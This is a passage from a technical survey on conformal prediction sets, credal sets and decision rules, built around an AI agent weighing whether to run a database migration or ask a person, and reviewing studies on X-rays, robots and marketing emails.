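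Assigning each portion of probability to the worst outcome it can reach gives an upper expected loss of 0.70 × 0 + 0.27 × 4 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 31.08.

| | Prediction set at α = 0.05 | All p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of severe harm | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Probability of any harm | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Upper expected loss of going ahead | 53.8 | 31.08 |

Chau and colleagues show that the credal set built from all the p-values contains exactly the distributions that, for every α, give the prediction set at level α a probability of at least 1 − α. This credal set therefore lies inside the one built from the prediction set at any single α.

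The prediction sets can also be recovered from this credal set. *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) proves that the conformal set at level α is the credal set's highest-density region, the smallest set of outcomes whose lower probability is 1 − α. With only a few outcomes, there may be no set whose lower probability is exactly 1 − α, so Chau and colleagues require at least 1 − α. In the example, the outcome "no harm" alone has a lower probability of 0.70, below the 0.95 required when α = 0.05. Adding "minor harm" raises it to 0.97, so the region is the same two outcomes as before. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows directly from a theorem published in 2001, but they connect it to conformal prediction.

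Chau and colleagues tested whether the extra detail is useful when an image classifier can decline to answer. On the ImageNetV2 dataset, the classifier rejected the most uncertain images first, and they averaged its accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 90%. Ranking the images by a summary of all the p-values gave an average accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 87.1% for the best ranking by set size. But with three other nonconformity scores, ranking by the model's own top probability did better than ranking by any of the p-value summaries in all seven test conditions.

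More data can lower the upper expected loss under this construction, but only slowly. With 99 past cases, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the upper expected loss of going ahead is at least 10, however safe the migration looks. The agent needs at least 125 past cases before that upper expected loss can fall below the 8 units lost by asking.

### When no outcome has a p-value of 1

Cella and Martin's construction works only if some outcome has a p-value of 1 (or, with infinitely many outcomes, if the p-values come arbitrarily close to 1). They call this condition consonance. The total probability of all outcomes must be 1, but the construction limits it to the largest p-value. If the largest p-value is 0.60, no distribution meets the limit, so the credal set is empty.

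Consonance usually holds for numerical outcomes. If the score is the distance from the model's prediction, the predicted value has a score of 0 and therefore a p-value of 1. Consonance can fail when there are only a few possible outcomes. Suppose the model gave a high probability to the correct outcome in nearly every past migration, but gives the three possible outcomes of a new one probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The p-values might then be 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. All three are below α = 0.05, so the prediction set is empty, which is a sign to the agent that this case is unlike the past ones.

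Caprio and colleagues describe two repairs, both from earlier work by Cella and Martin:

| Repair | New p-values | Upper probability of any harm | Upper expected loss of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only the largest p-value to 1 | 1, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.03 | 10.08 |
| Divide every p-value by the largest | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 252 |

Both repairs preserve marginal coverage, since neither lowers any p-value. Caprio and colleagues call the first more efficient because it gives a smaller credal set. Chau and colleagues also use it but note that it removes the warning an empty set would have given. Here it makes the strange migration look about three times safer than the ordinary one, even though its expected loss under the model's own probabilities is above 300. An agent that uses this repair should at least keep the original top p-value, which Chau and colleagues suggest reporting separately.

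### Does the credal set contain the true distribution?

Caprio and colleagues conclude that the credal set built from the p-values contains the true distribution. A variation on their example shows that this is too strong. They observe 20 A's, 30 B's and 50 C's, and obtain p-values of 21/101, 51/101 and 1, so the upper probability of A is about 0.21. If the true probabilities were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the true distribution would be outside the set. Such a sample wouldn't be unusual, because 20 or fewer A's would occur about 15% of the time.

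A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of the old database format. Migrations involving that format have a 0.5 probability of severe harm, so going ahead has an expected loss of 500. The two credal sets give upper expected losses of 53.8 and 31.08, and neither set contains the true distribution for these migrations. The 31.08 figure is exactly the average expected loss over all 100 migrations. The p-values describe the whole mixture of cases, and the marginal guarantee doesn't make them correct for the case at hand. Wang and Dobriban avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming conditional coverage, which they accept is generally unattainable in practice.

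Cella and Martin prove a property they call strong validity. For any event, the chance that it both has an upper probability of α or less and happens is at most α. If an agent dismisses severe harm whenever its upper probability is 0.03 or less, then over the long run it will wrongly dismiss severe harm in at most 3% of all migrations. Severe harm could still follow more than 3% of the dismissals. If the agent dismissed it in only 6% of migrations, half of those could end in severe harm.

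The credal set can also be wider than the agent's knowledge justifies. Suppose a million past migrations had ended in the same proportions as before, and the agent could not tell one kind of migration from another. It would then have good reason to put the probability of harm very close to 0.30. But the p-values would hardly change, so the credal set would still allow any probability of harm from 0 to about 0.30. Chau and colleagues therefore interpret the set's width as a mixture of chance and ignorance, and don't try to separate them.

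The range starts at 0 because the set always includes the distribution that makes the top-ranked outcome certain. Caprio and colleagues call this a distortion. In their example, the set extends towards certainty about C, even though half the observations were A or B.

Conformal prediction avoids the belief inertia of a completely ignorant agent. Caprio and colleagues observe that the method seems to start from complete ignorance and still reaches an informative set. They conjecture that it can do this because it doesn't meet all of Walley's conditions for coherence. Part of the explanation may be that the method controls an average error rate and doesn't have to accommodate every prior distribution the agent might have had.

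### Calibrating on distributions

Conformal prediction can also produce a credal set directly if each past case comes with a distribution over outcomes, not just the outcome that occurred. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) trains a model to predict these distributions, then measures the distance between the predicted and actual distributions for each held-back case. The same ranking method then gives a radius, and the credal set for a new case contains every distribution within that radius of the model's prediction. If the cases are exchangeable, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. The *probly* software package (2026) includes this method.

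One common distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the radius is 0.05 and the model again predicts 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The probability of any harm then ranges from 0.25 to 0.35. The upper expected loss is 0.28 × 4 + 0.07 × 1,000 = 71.12, reached by moving 0.05 of probability from no harm to severe harm. Unlike the set built from p-values, this set excludes the distribution in which the migration is certain to be harmless.

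*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) uses a different score and proves that the resulting set is always closed and convex. Its method doesn't need consonance either. *CREDO* (2026) reverses the order for numerical outcomes. It first builds a credal set for each case, then uses conformal calibration to correct the prediction intervals derived from that set.

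The guarantee for distributions is still marginal, so if one kind of migration makes up 5% of cases, its true distribution could fall outside the credal set every time. When the set does contain the true distribution, the agent can rely on the set's upper expected loss. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls credal sets with this marginal guarantee partially valid, and shows that they yield prediction sets with the desired conditional coverage in at least the share of cases that the guarantee covers.

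The main obstacle is getting the distributions. Javanmardi and colleagues used a language dataset in which many people had labelled each example, and treated the spread of labels as the distribution. They accept that these are only noisy versions of the true probabilities. For a migration, the spread of reviewers' opinions may have little to do with the chance of harm, and the migration happens only once. If the agent recorded each past result as a distribution that gives 100% to what happened, the guarantee would again cover outcomes rather than probabilities.

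## How should an agent act on a conformal prediction set?

A coverage guarantee doesn't determine what an agent should do. In the migration with three possible outcomes, going ahead loses 0 units if there is no harm, 4 if the harm is minor and 1,000 if it is severe, while asking a person always loses 8. At α = 0.05, the prediction set includes the no-harm and minor-harm outcomes but excludes severe harm. Each of the two main rules for acting on such a set has a proof that it is optimal, but the agent should go ahead under one and ask under the other.

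### The best worst case inside the set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study an agent that maximises value at risk, the utility level that an action reaches or exceeds with a stated probability, such as 95%. For each case X, the agent chooses an action a(X) and a certificate ν(X), a utility that the action is supposed to reach. The certificates must hold in at least a share 1 − α of cases:

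Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the outcome and u gives the utility. Subject to this condition, the agent wants its certificates to be as high as possible on average.

Under their rule, the agent picks the action with the highest worst-case utility inside the prediction set. In the migration, the worst loss inside the set is 4 for going ahead and 8 for asking, so the agent goes ahead.

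Kiyani and colleagues prove that this in-set max-min rule is minimax optimal when α is below 0.5 and the agent knows only the prediction sets and their marginal coverage. No other policy can guarantee a higher value at risk, whatever distribution the cases come from. To see why, suppose the same case always comes up, and its outcome is always the member of the set that is worst for the chosen action. The set always contains the truth, so this distribution satisfies the coverage requirement, and no policy can guarantee more than its worst utility inside the set. The in-set rule reaches that limit because, whenever the set contains the truth, the chosen action does at least as well as its worst result inside the set.

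The proof gives the rule only limited support, because it compares policies only by the hardest case they might face. Suppose some migrations have severe harm in their prediction sets. For those, the agent can do no better than ask, which certifies a loss of 8. A policy of asking about every migration also certifies a loss of 8 everywhere, so it is minimax optimal too, even though the agent could certify a loss of 4 here. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives an argument that applies to each case separately. If the set has coverage of at least 1 − α in the case at hand, the in-set rule's action has a value at risk at least as high as its worst utility in the set. But that requires conditional coverage, which conformal methods generally can't provide.

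### Designing sets for value at risk

Kiyani and colleagues prove that an agent maximising value at risk can do as well with prediction sets as with the full distribution, if the sets are designed for it. Their construction starts from the best actions and certificates that an agent with the full distribution could find. For each case, the set contains every outcome in which the chosen action achieves at least its certified utility. The set then contains the true outcome exactly when the certificate holds, so it has the required coverage, and the in-set rule certifies at least as much utility as the original certificate.

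However, such a set already has the decision built into it, because it depends on the utilities. An owner who valued the records differently would need different sets. An ordinary conformal set is built without using the utilities, so it has no decision built into it.

To build the sets in practice, Kiyani and colleagues propose risk-averse calibration (RAC). It starts by working out how much coverage each case should get. For the migration, the model's probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 give these possibilities:

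| Prediction set | Coverage according to the model | Best action | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.70 | Go ahead | 0 |
| No harm, minor harm | 0.98 | Go ahead | 4 |
| All three outcomes | 1 | Ask | 8 |

A single number β sets the weight on coverage. In every case, RAC picks the set that minimizes certified loss minus β times coverage. Here it picks the middle set if β is between about 14 and 200. A higher β gives larger sets and more caution.

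RAC then uses past cases to set β. For each possible outcome of the new case, it treats that outcome as true and finds the smallest β at which the sets cover at least a share 1 − α of the cases, old and new. The outcome stays in the final set if it belongs to the new case's set at that β. If the cases are exchangeable, the final sets have the usual marginal coverage.

Marginal coverage limits the overall failure rate, but not the failure rate for each action. Asking always loses exactly 8, so its certificate never fails. If the agent asks about 90 migrations in every 100 and runs the other 10, all five permitted failures could be among the 10 it runs. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) therefore seeks a separate guarantee for each chosen action.

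### Counting the losses outside the set

The loss of 1,000 doesn't appear in the table above. If severe harm caused a loss of a million instead, RAC would build the same set and the agent would still go ahead. As Simeone points out, value at risk limits how often an action fails but not how severe the failures are.

Wang and Dobriban therefore judge an action by its expected loss, under the worst distribution that respects the coverage guarantee. Their formula, which gave 53.8 for going ahead, follows in a few steps. Let I be the action's worst loss inside the prediction set and O its worst loss outside. If a distribution gives the set a total probability of q, the expected loss is at most

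qI + (1 − q)O.

Coverage requires q to be between 1 − α and 1. The expression is a straight-line function of q, so it is highest at one end of that range. At q = 1 it equals I, and at q = 1 − α it equals (1 − α)I + αO, which is larger whenever O is larger than I. The highest possible expected loss is therefore

I + α · max(O − I, 0).

Some distribution always reaches this value. If O is larger than I, that distribution assigns probability 1 − α to the worst outcome inside the set and α to the worst outcome outside. Otherwise, it assigns probability 1 to the worst outcome inside the set.

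Here q ranges over the credal set that coverage defines. An action's highest expected loss across that set is the negative of its lower expectation, so choosing the action that minimizes it is Γ-maximin. If we set α to 0 in the formula but keep the same prediction set, we get the in-set rule, which treats every outcome outside that set as impossible.

Since 53.8 is more than the 8 units lost by asking, the agent asks. With the same set, it would go ahead only if 4 + 996α were less than 8, which requires α to be below about 0.004. But changing α also changes the set. The p-value of severe harm is 0.03, so at any lower α the set includes severe harm:

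| α | Prediction set | Worst loss of going ahead inside the set | Worst expected loss of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | All three outcomes | 1,000 (ask) | 1,000 (ask) |
| 0.05 | No harm, minor harm | 4 (go ahead) | 53.8 (ask) |
| 0.30 | No harm | 0 (go ahead) | 300 (ask) |

Under the in-set rule, whoever sets α to 0.02 or 0.05 effectively decides whether the migration runs. Under the expected-loss rule, the agent asks at every α, because it has only 99 past cases and needs at least 249 before the p-value of severe harm can fall below 0.004.

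Asking is right here for anyone who cares about expected loss, because going ahead loses about 31 on average. But the expected-loss rule would ask at α = 0.05 even if severe harm had followed only one migration in a million, because it uses α in place of the actual probability. Its proof also has the same gap as the in-set rule's, since a policy of always asking can match the rule's guarantee.

Conditional value at risk is another way to take severity into account. It is the average result in the worst α share of cases. The worst 5 of every 100 migrations are 3 with severe harm and 2 with minor harm, so going ahead has an average loss of (3 × 1,000 + 2 × 4)/5, or about 602, in those cases. Simeone shows that this is also a worst case over a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its estimated probability. (Severe harm can then have a probability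 of up to 0.6.)

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) derives a rule of this kind that also produces a prediction set, but picks the action with the smallest average excess loss outside that set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) warns that a credal set built around a single estimate offers no protection if the estimate is too inaccurate, so it takes the worst case over a broader credal set. As the share of cases in the tail shrinks towards zero, its rule approaches the in-set rule applied to the outcomes that are plausible under the credal set.

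### Designing sets for expected loss

Wang and Dobriban's method, risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP), also puts a weight on coverage and calibrates that weight on past cases, so its sets have the same marginal guarantee as RAC's. Unlike RAC, it scores an action at coverage level t as t times the loss that the action has probability t of not exceeding, plus (1 − t) times the action's worst possible loss.

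With the model's probabilities, going ahead scores 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 23.92 at a coverage of 0.98. This is more than 8, so the planned action is to ask, and ROCP puts all three outcomes in the set. If the model gave severe harm a probability of only 0.001, going ahead would score about 5 at a coverage of 0.999. The planned action would then be to go ahead, and ROCP would leave severe harm out of the set unless the price of coverage was above about 3,000.

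Yet the agent would still ask, because the last step of the algorithm compares the actions again on the finished set using the overall α of 0.05, which brings back the figure of 53.8. The set and the final choice therefore rest on different assumptions about how likely a miss is in this case. If the agent followed the original plan, it would avoid some needless questions, but it would be relying on the model's figure of 0.001, which the calibration doesn't check. The proof behind the last step assumes conditional coverage, so the case for ROCP depends heavily on experiments.

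### X-rays, films and traffic

Both papers tested their methods on the COVID-19 Radiography Database, which contains chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. An image classifier estimated the probability of each label, and the agent chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Kiyani and colleagues used utilities from 0, for taking no action on pneumonia or COVID-19, to 10, for the best response to each condition. They compared RAC with agents that applied the in-set rule to three other kinds of conformal set, and with an agent that calibrated the classifier's probabilities and then maximised expected utility.

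RAC certified more utility than the other conformal methods at every α. The agent that maximised expected utility had the highest average utility, but it took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. At α = 0.02, RAC reduced that figure to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

The comparison is weaker evidence about expected utility than it seems. With these utilities, taking no action can beat further testing only if the probability of "normal" is above 0.5. The forecasts must therefore have given most of the COVID-19 patients a probability above 0.5 of being normal. Much of the improvement probably came from RAC's protection against bad forecasts.

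Kiyani and colleagues also used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film was worth the user's rating minus 3, and not recommending it was worth 0. At α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films rated 1 or 2 than the expected-utility agent did, but its average utility was 15% lower.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the same utilities converted to losses. ROCP's average loss was slightly higher than RAC's, but it made fewer critical mistakes, meaning the worst choice for a given illness. They then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of α, while ROCP's stayed stable and nearly matched the expected-utility agent's. ROCP also made almost no critical mistakes.

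The losses they used explain much of this pattern. When the set contains a single label, the in-set rule picks the best treatment for that label. The expected-loss rule switches to further testing once α is large enough:

| Label in the set | In-set rule | α above which the expected-loss rule tests, original losses | The same, with severe mistakes ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No action | 0.6 | 0.06 |
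| Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 0.6 | 0.045 |
| COVID-19 | Quarantine | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Nobody would use an α of 0.5, so with the original losses the two rules make the same choice for these sets in practice. With the higher losses, they choose differently at values of α that people use. When Wang and Dobriban applied both rules to the same ordinary conformal sets, the expected-loss rule did consistently better at α = 0.05 and above.

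Their other test was a simplified driving task based on BDD100K, a dataset of road images. An object detector estimated whether something was close ahead, on the left or on the right, and the agent could stop, swerve left, swerve right or keep going. A collision lost 60 units. Suppose the prediction set contains two possibilities, a completely clear road and an obstacle ahead with both sides clear. Swerving left loses at most 5 in either case and stopping loses at most 6, so an agent using the in-set rule swerves left. But if there is actually a vehicle on the left, swerving left loses up to 65. An agent using the expected-loss rule stops if α is above 1/60, or about 0.017.

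In the experiment, RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03. ROCP matched or beat every other method on average loss at every α tested. The task used single images and made-up loss values, so the results support the reasoning about rare, large losses more than they show how either rule would perform on a road.

### Asking whenever the set has several members

An earlier rule doesn't use losses. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for "not listed here". Conformal prediction then narrows these to a set that contains the correct step with a chosen probability. If one step is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. For example, if someone asks the robot to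 put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the set leaves out the right one. A set with 85% coverage therefore gives a success rate of at least 85%. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each past sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

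In a sorting task with toy food, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. A method that adds options until the model's own probabilities reach a threshold, tuned to give the same rate of correct plans, asked at 72%. KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, close to its 75% target, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. With a weaker language model, KnowNo still met the target for correct plans but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

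The rule treats every mistake as equally bad and leaves out the loss from asking. Ren and colleagues built sets of possible steps, but the same problems arise if an agent applies the rule to a set of outcomes. The migration's set contains no harm and minor harm, so the agent would ask, even though going ahead is better than asking in both outcomes. If the set contained only no harm, the agent would go ahead without considering severe harm, which could still have a probability of 5% and an expected loss of 50.

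### What the set doesn't tell the agent

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set gives no indication of which members are more credible, and so no measure of how large the risks are. Someone who has calibrated probabilities and wants to minimise expected loss knows exactly what to do with them. For someone with only a prediction set, Hullman and colleagues find no single best procedure. They list several ways people might use a set, and in the migration these lead to different choices:

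| How the decision maker uses the set | Expected loss of going ahead | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the outcomes in the set as equally likely and ignores the rest | 2 | Go ahead |
| Gives the set 95% and the rest 5%, dividing the 95% by past frequencies | about 51 | Ask |
| Looks up how often each outcome has followed this set | about 31 | Ask |

The last approach is the best of these, and a software agent could easily keep the records it requires. The approach becomes unreliable when there are many possible outcomes, because most prediction sets will have appeared only a few times.

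Hullman and colleagues accept that the in-set rule may suit cautious decisions such as medical treatment, but they question whether coverage should come first. Kiyani and colleagues fix the coverage and then maximise utility. Many decision makers, however, may care more about their losses than about how often a set contains the truth. Hullman and colleagues suggest instead requiring a minimum utility and then maximising coverage.

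The objection is strongest when a person sees only the finished set. An agent that runs the conformal method itself also has the p-values and the model's probabilities, so it doesn't need to discard them before deciding.

### Other rules on the same sets

Instead of Γ-maximin, an agent could apply E-admissibility to the distributions that respect coverage. This rule permits both actions in the migration, because going ahead is better than asking if severe harm has a probability of 0 (an expected loss of at most 4), but asking is better if that probability is 0.05 (an expected loss of at least 50 from going ahead). Maximality also permits both, since it agrees with E-admissibility when there are only two actions. The agent would then need another rule to choose between them, and under Levi's security test it would ask.

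An agent using minimax regret should also ask. Going ahead could be up to 45.8 worse than asking, while asking could be at most 8 worse. But minimax regret is less cautious than Γ-maximin. With the same prediction set, the agent would go ahead if α were below about 0.012, roughly three times the limit under Γ-maximin.

An agent following any of these rules would go ahead with the migration if it ignored outcomes outside the set, because going ahead loses less than asking in both outcomes inside it. The rules therefore lead to different choices only because they treat the remaining 5% differently.

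The rules can also differ in how they treat the outcomes inside a set. Suppose an X-ray's prediction set contains "normal" and "COVID-19". With the original losses, the in-set rule selects further testing, whose loss is at most 6. E-admissibility, applied to those two labels alone, rules out only antibiotics, because each of the other actions is best for some probability of COVID-19. Taking no action is best below about 0.43, quarantine is best above 0.5, and further testing is best in between.

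## What changes when the agent's action affects the outcome?

The rules for acting on a prediction set assume a single unknown outcome that the agent's choice doesn't affect. This is true when diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray, because prescribing antibiotics doesn't change whether the patient already has it. But an agent choosing between two migration scripts does affect the outcome, since script A might damage records that script B would leave intact.

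When actions affect outcomes, statisticians who study cause and effect use potential outcomes. Each action a has its own random variable, Y(a), which is the outcome if the agent took that action. If the agent runs script A instead of script B, it learns Y(A) but never Y(B). It therefore needs a separate prediction set for each action.

### Why 95% for each action isn't enough

Suppose the agent runs whichever script has the better worst case in its set, and its sets turn out as follows:

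| Migrations out of 100 | Set for script A | Set for script B | Agent runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe (wrong) | Safe or damaged | A | Damaged |
| 5 | Safe or damaged | Safe (wrong) | B | Damaged |
| 90 | Safe (right) | Safe (right) | Either | Safe |

Each script's set is wrong in 5 migrations out of 100, so each has 95% coverage. But the set for the script the agent runs is wrong in 10 out of 100, because the agent picks the script with the most favourable set, and a set can look favourable when it wrongly leaves out the harm.

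With k actions, the miss rate for the chosen action can be as high as kα, which is 20% for four scripts when α is 5%. The agent could restore 95% coverage for the chosen action by requiring a miss rate of at most α/k for each action. With four scripts, each would need 98.75% coverage, which makes the sets larger. This is more cautious than necessary if the errors tend to occur in the same migrations.

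### Covering the action the agent picks

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, propose a requirement that applies directly to the chosen action. Let C(x, a) be the prediction set for action a in case x, and let π(x) be the action with the highest worst-case utility inside its own set. Policy-coupled coverage requires

Pr[Y(π(X)) ∈ C(X, π(X))] ≥ 1 − α.

The requirement is circular because the sets determine the action, and the action determines which set has to be right. The sets in the table don't meet the requirement at 90%.

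If the sets have policy-coupled coverage, the max-min rule's certificates hold in at least 95% of cases, for the same reason as with a single outcome. Zheng and Jin prove that if the agent knows only that its sets have this coverage, no other policy guarantees a higher value at risk. The coverage doesn't limit the outcomes of rejected actions, so an agent that switched to one might get the worst result that action can produce. As with the single-outcome theorem, though, a policy of always asking a person can guarantee an equally high value at risk.

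A stricter requirement is 95% coverage under every policy the agent might follow. Zheng and Jin prove that this doesn't lower the best average certificate. Given sets with policy-coupled coverage, one can enlarge the set of every rejected action until it includes all outcomes. The rejected actions look no better than before, so the agent's choice and certificate stay the same. Any other policy either makes the same choice as the agent or takes an action whose set includes every outcome, so its outcomes fall outside the sets no more often than the agent's do. But the enlarged sets are useless to a person who wants to overrule the agent and take a rejected action.

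### Building the sets from past records

Zheng and Jin's procedure breaks the circle by settling the policy before the final calibration. It splits the past records into three parts:

1. With the first part, it fits a model of the outcomes of each action.
2. With the second, it finds a weight on coverage, as in RAC, at which the model's estimated coverage averages at least 1 − α. This fixes the action the agent will take in each case.
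3. With the third, it keeps only the records in which the past decision maker took the action that the agent would take. It then adjusts the weight again until the sets have the required coverage, without changing the agent's choices.

The records that remain in the last step aren't a fair sample, so each one gets a weight inversely proportional to the probability that the past decision maker took that action. If engineers ran script A on 90% of small databases and 10% of large ones, a record of A on a large database has nine times the weight of one on a small database. The new case also has a weight. If that weight is 10 and α = 0.05, its set can't exclude any outcome unless the matching records have a total weight of at least 190.

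The method also assumes that the records include whatever influenced both the engineers' choices and the results. If engineers avoided script A whenever they had an unrecorded suspicion that it would fail, the records would make it look more reliable than it is. And if nobody ran a script in a certain kind of case, the records can't show what it would do there.

### Simulated cases and marketing emails

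Zheng and Jin ran 20 simulations, each with 30,000 cases, three actions and four outcomes. At every α from 0.02 to 0.20, their method had the highest average certificate, and its coverage stayed close to the target. Coverage was slightly below the target for RAC, which doesn't account for the action's effect on the outcome. An uncalibrated version that relied on the fitted model also missed the target and had the lowest certificates.

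They then used a randomised trial with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom received a marketing email. The agent decides whom to email, and the outcome is whether the customer visits the website:

| | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The new method again had higher certificates than RAC at every α, while RAC had more coverage than it needed. At small α, the improvement came from customers the agent didn't email, because the new method more often ruled out a visit from them, which raises the certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. At larger α, it emailed more people, nearly all with a certificate of 0.90.

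An action with a higher certificate can have a worse average result. Suppose a customer would visit with probability 0.3 after an email and 0.2 without one. Emailing is then worth 0.34 on average, and not emailing is worth 0.37. Even with a perfect model, the method would email this customer if its weight on coverage were between about 0.33 and 0.93. The certificate of 0.90 would then fail 70% of the time. A guarantee that holds on average across customers allows this as long as the certificates for other customers seldom fail.

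### A guarantee for each action taken

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* tackles this problem for outcomes that the action doesn't affect. Among the cases in which the agent takes any given action, the set must contain the truth at least 1 − α of the time:

Pr[Y ∈ C(X) | π(X) = a] ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

The method gives each action its own weight on coverage. Raising one weight can enlarge the sets for that action and lead the agent to choose a different action in some cases, so the algorithm has to search for all the weights together. The resulting policy can be more cautious than necessary. For example, if a specialised treatment suits only a few easy cases, an agent that chose its policy directly could reserve the treatment for them, while one using the set-based rule may choose a safe default instead.

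On the chest X-rays at α = 0.05, the researchers compared the method with RAC:

| | RAC | Action-conditional method |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels in the set | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Patients sent for further testing | 68.4% | 91.3% |
| Patients given no action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Patients quarantined | 0% | 2.7% |

The method seems a good deal more conservative in its actions, since it sends nine patients in ten for further testing. This probably explains much of the fall in critical errors, although the researchers cite the small increase in set size as evidence that the method isn't just more conservative. Its worst-case utility was slightly lower than RAC's. In a separate check on one rarely chosen action, coverage was 92.7%, above RAC's 87.1% but below the guaranteed 95%. The shortfall may be because the theorem assumes that the search for weights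 is solved exactly, while the algorithm only approximates the solution.

An agent choosing between scripts would need a guarantee that holds for each action separately and allows the action to affect the outcome. Policy-coupled coverage allows for this effect, but its guarantee is only an average over all the actions taken. The action-conditional method gives a guarantee for each action but doesn't allow the action to affect the outcome.

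Averaging over actions also matters for *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones. The agent carries out an action only if the action's risk score is below a threshold. The threshold is calibrated so that harmful executions are expected to make up less than a set share of all proposed actions, such as 1%. With a 1% limit, if the agent carries out only a tenth of the proposed actions, up to 10% of those it carries out could do harm.

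### When the agent's choices change the data

All these guarantees assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, apart from the reweighting in Zheng and Jin's method. An agent that acts repeatedly can break this assumption through its own actions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of agents that update their safety margins. The new margins change the agents' behavior, which can change the errors the margins must allow for.

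*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has a safe policy and wants to try a bolder one. If the agent estimates the risk of many candidate policies from data and picks the boldest that looks safe, it repeats the mistake with the two scripts, because it favours candidates whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

The method requires the agent to know how often each candidate policy would take each action, but not what would follow. It caps the new policy's probability of each action at a multiple of the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy runs migrations unaided 1% of the time and asks otherwise, while the bold policy does each half the time. With a cap of 5, the bold policy's 50% chance of running a migration unaided falls to 5%, which rescaling raises to about 9%. The method raises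 the cap step by step, reweights past records to estimate the harm at each step, and stops before the estimate passes the limit. The expected harm then exceeds the limit by at most a term that depends on how far a single record could move the cap.

In a test on designing sequences that mimic biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled agent's proposals soon broke the constraints. Limiting that share to somewhat above 60% improved the final designs, apparently because the agent wasted fewer trials. Such a limit would be too loose for destroying records, but in another test, on choosing training data, the method kept violations within a 20% limit. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is an average and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

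Their method assumes that only the agent's behaviour changes. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, also allow the world to change in response. When a bank moves its credit threshold, it changes who gets a loan, and having a loan can change whether someone defaults. The bank can keep retraining its predictor until it is the best one for the data that result from using it, and the bank wants coverage at that stable point.

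The difficulty depends on L, which limits how far the data distribution can shift for a given change in the predictor. If L is below 1, the bank needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would without feedback, or 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every such environment. In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of repayment multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. These are worst-case results, and L depends on how one measures the distance between predictors, so the multipliers are only a rough guide for a real system.

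### Adjusting caution after each result

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without exchangeability and without prediction sets. A number λ_t sets how boldly the agent acts at step t. After seeing its loss ℓ_t, which is between 0 and 1, the agent updates

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmless step raises λ by 0.005 and a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.095, so the agent needs 19 harmless steps to become as bold as it was before the loss.

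The method needs a safe fallback, meaning a level λ_safe such that K steps at or below it have an average loss of at most ε. The average loss after t steps, for t of at least K, is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Losses above the target push λ down, but λ can't keep falling, because the losses shrink once λ is below λ_safe. Adding up the updates gives the bound, which holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

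Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy plaza, using one video of real pedestrians. The robot's target was to stay an average of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. At the smallest step size, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. At three larger step sizes, it avoided collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that built prediction sets around the pedestrians took 25 to 27 seconds and also had collisions.

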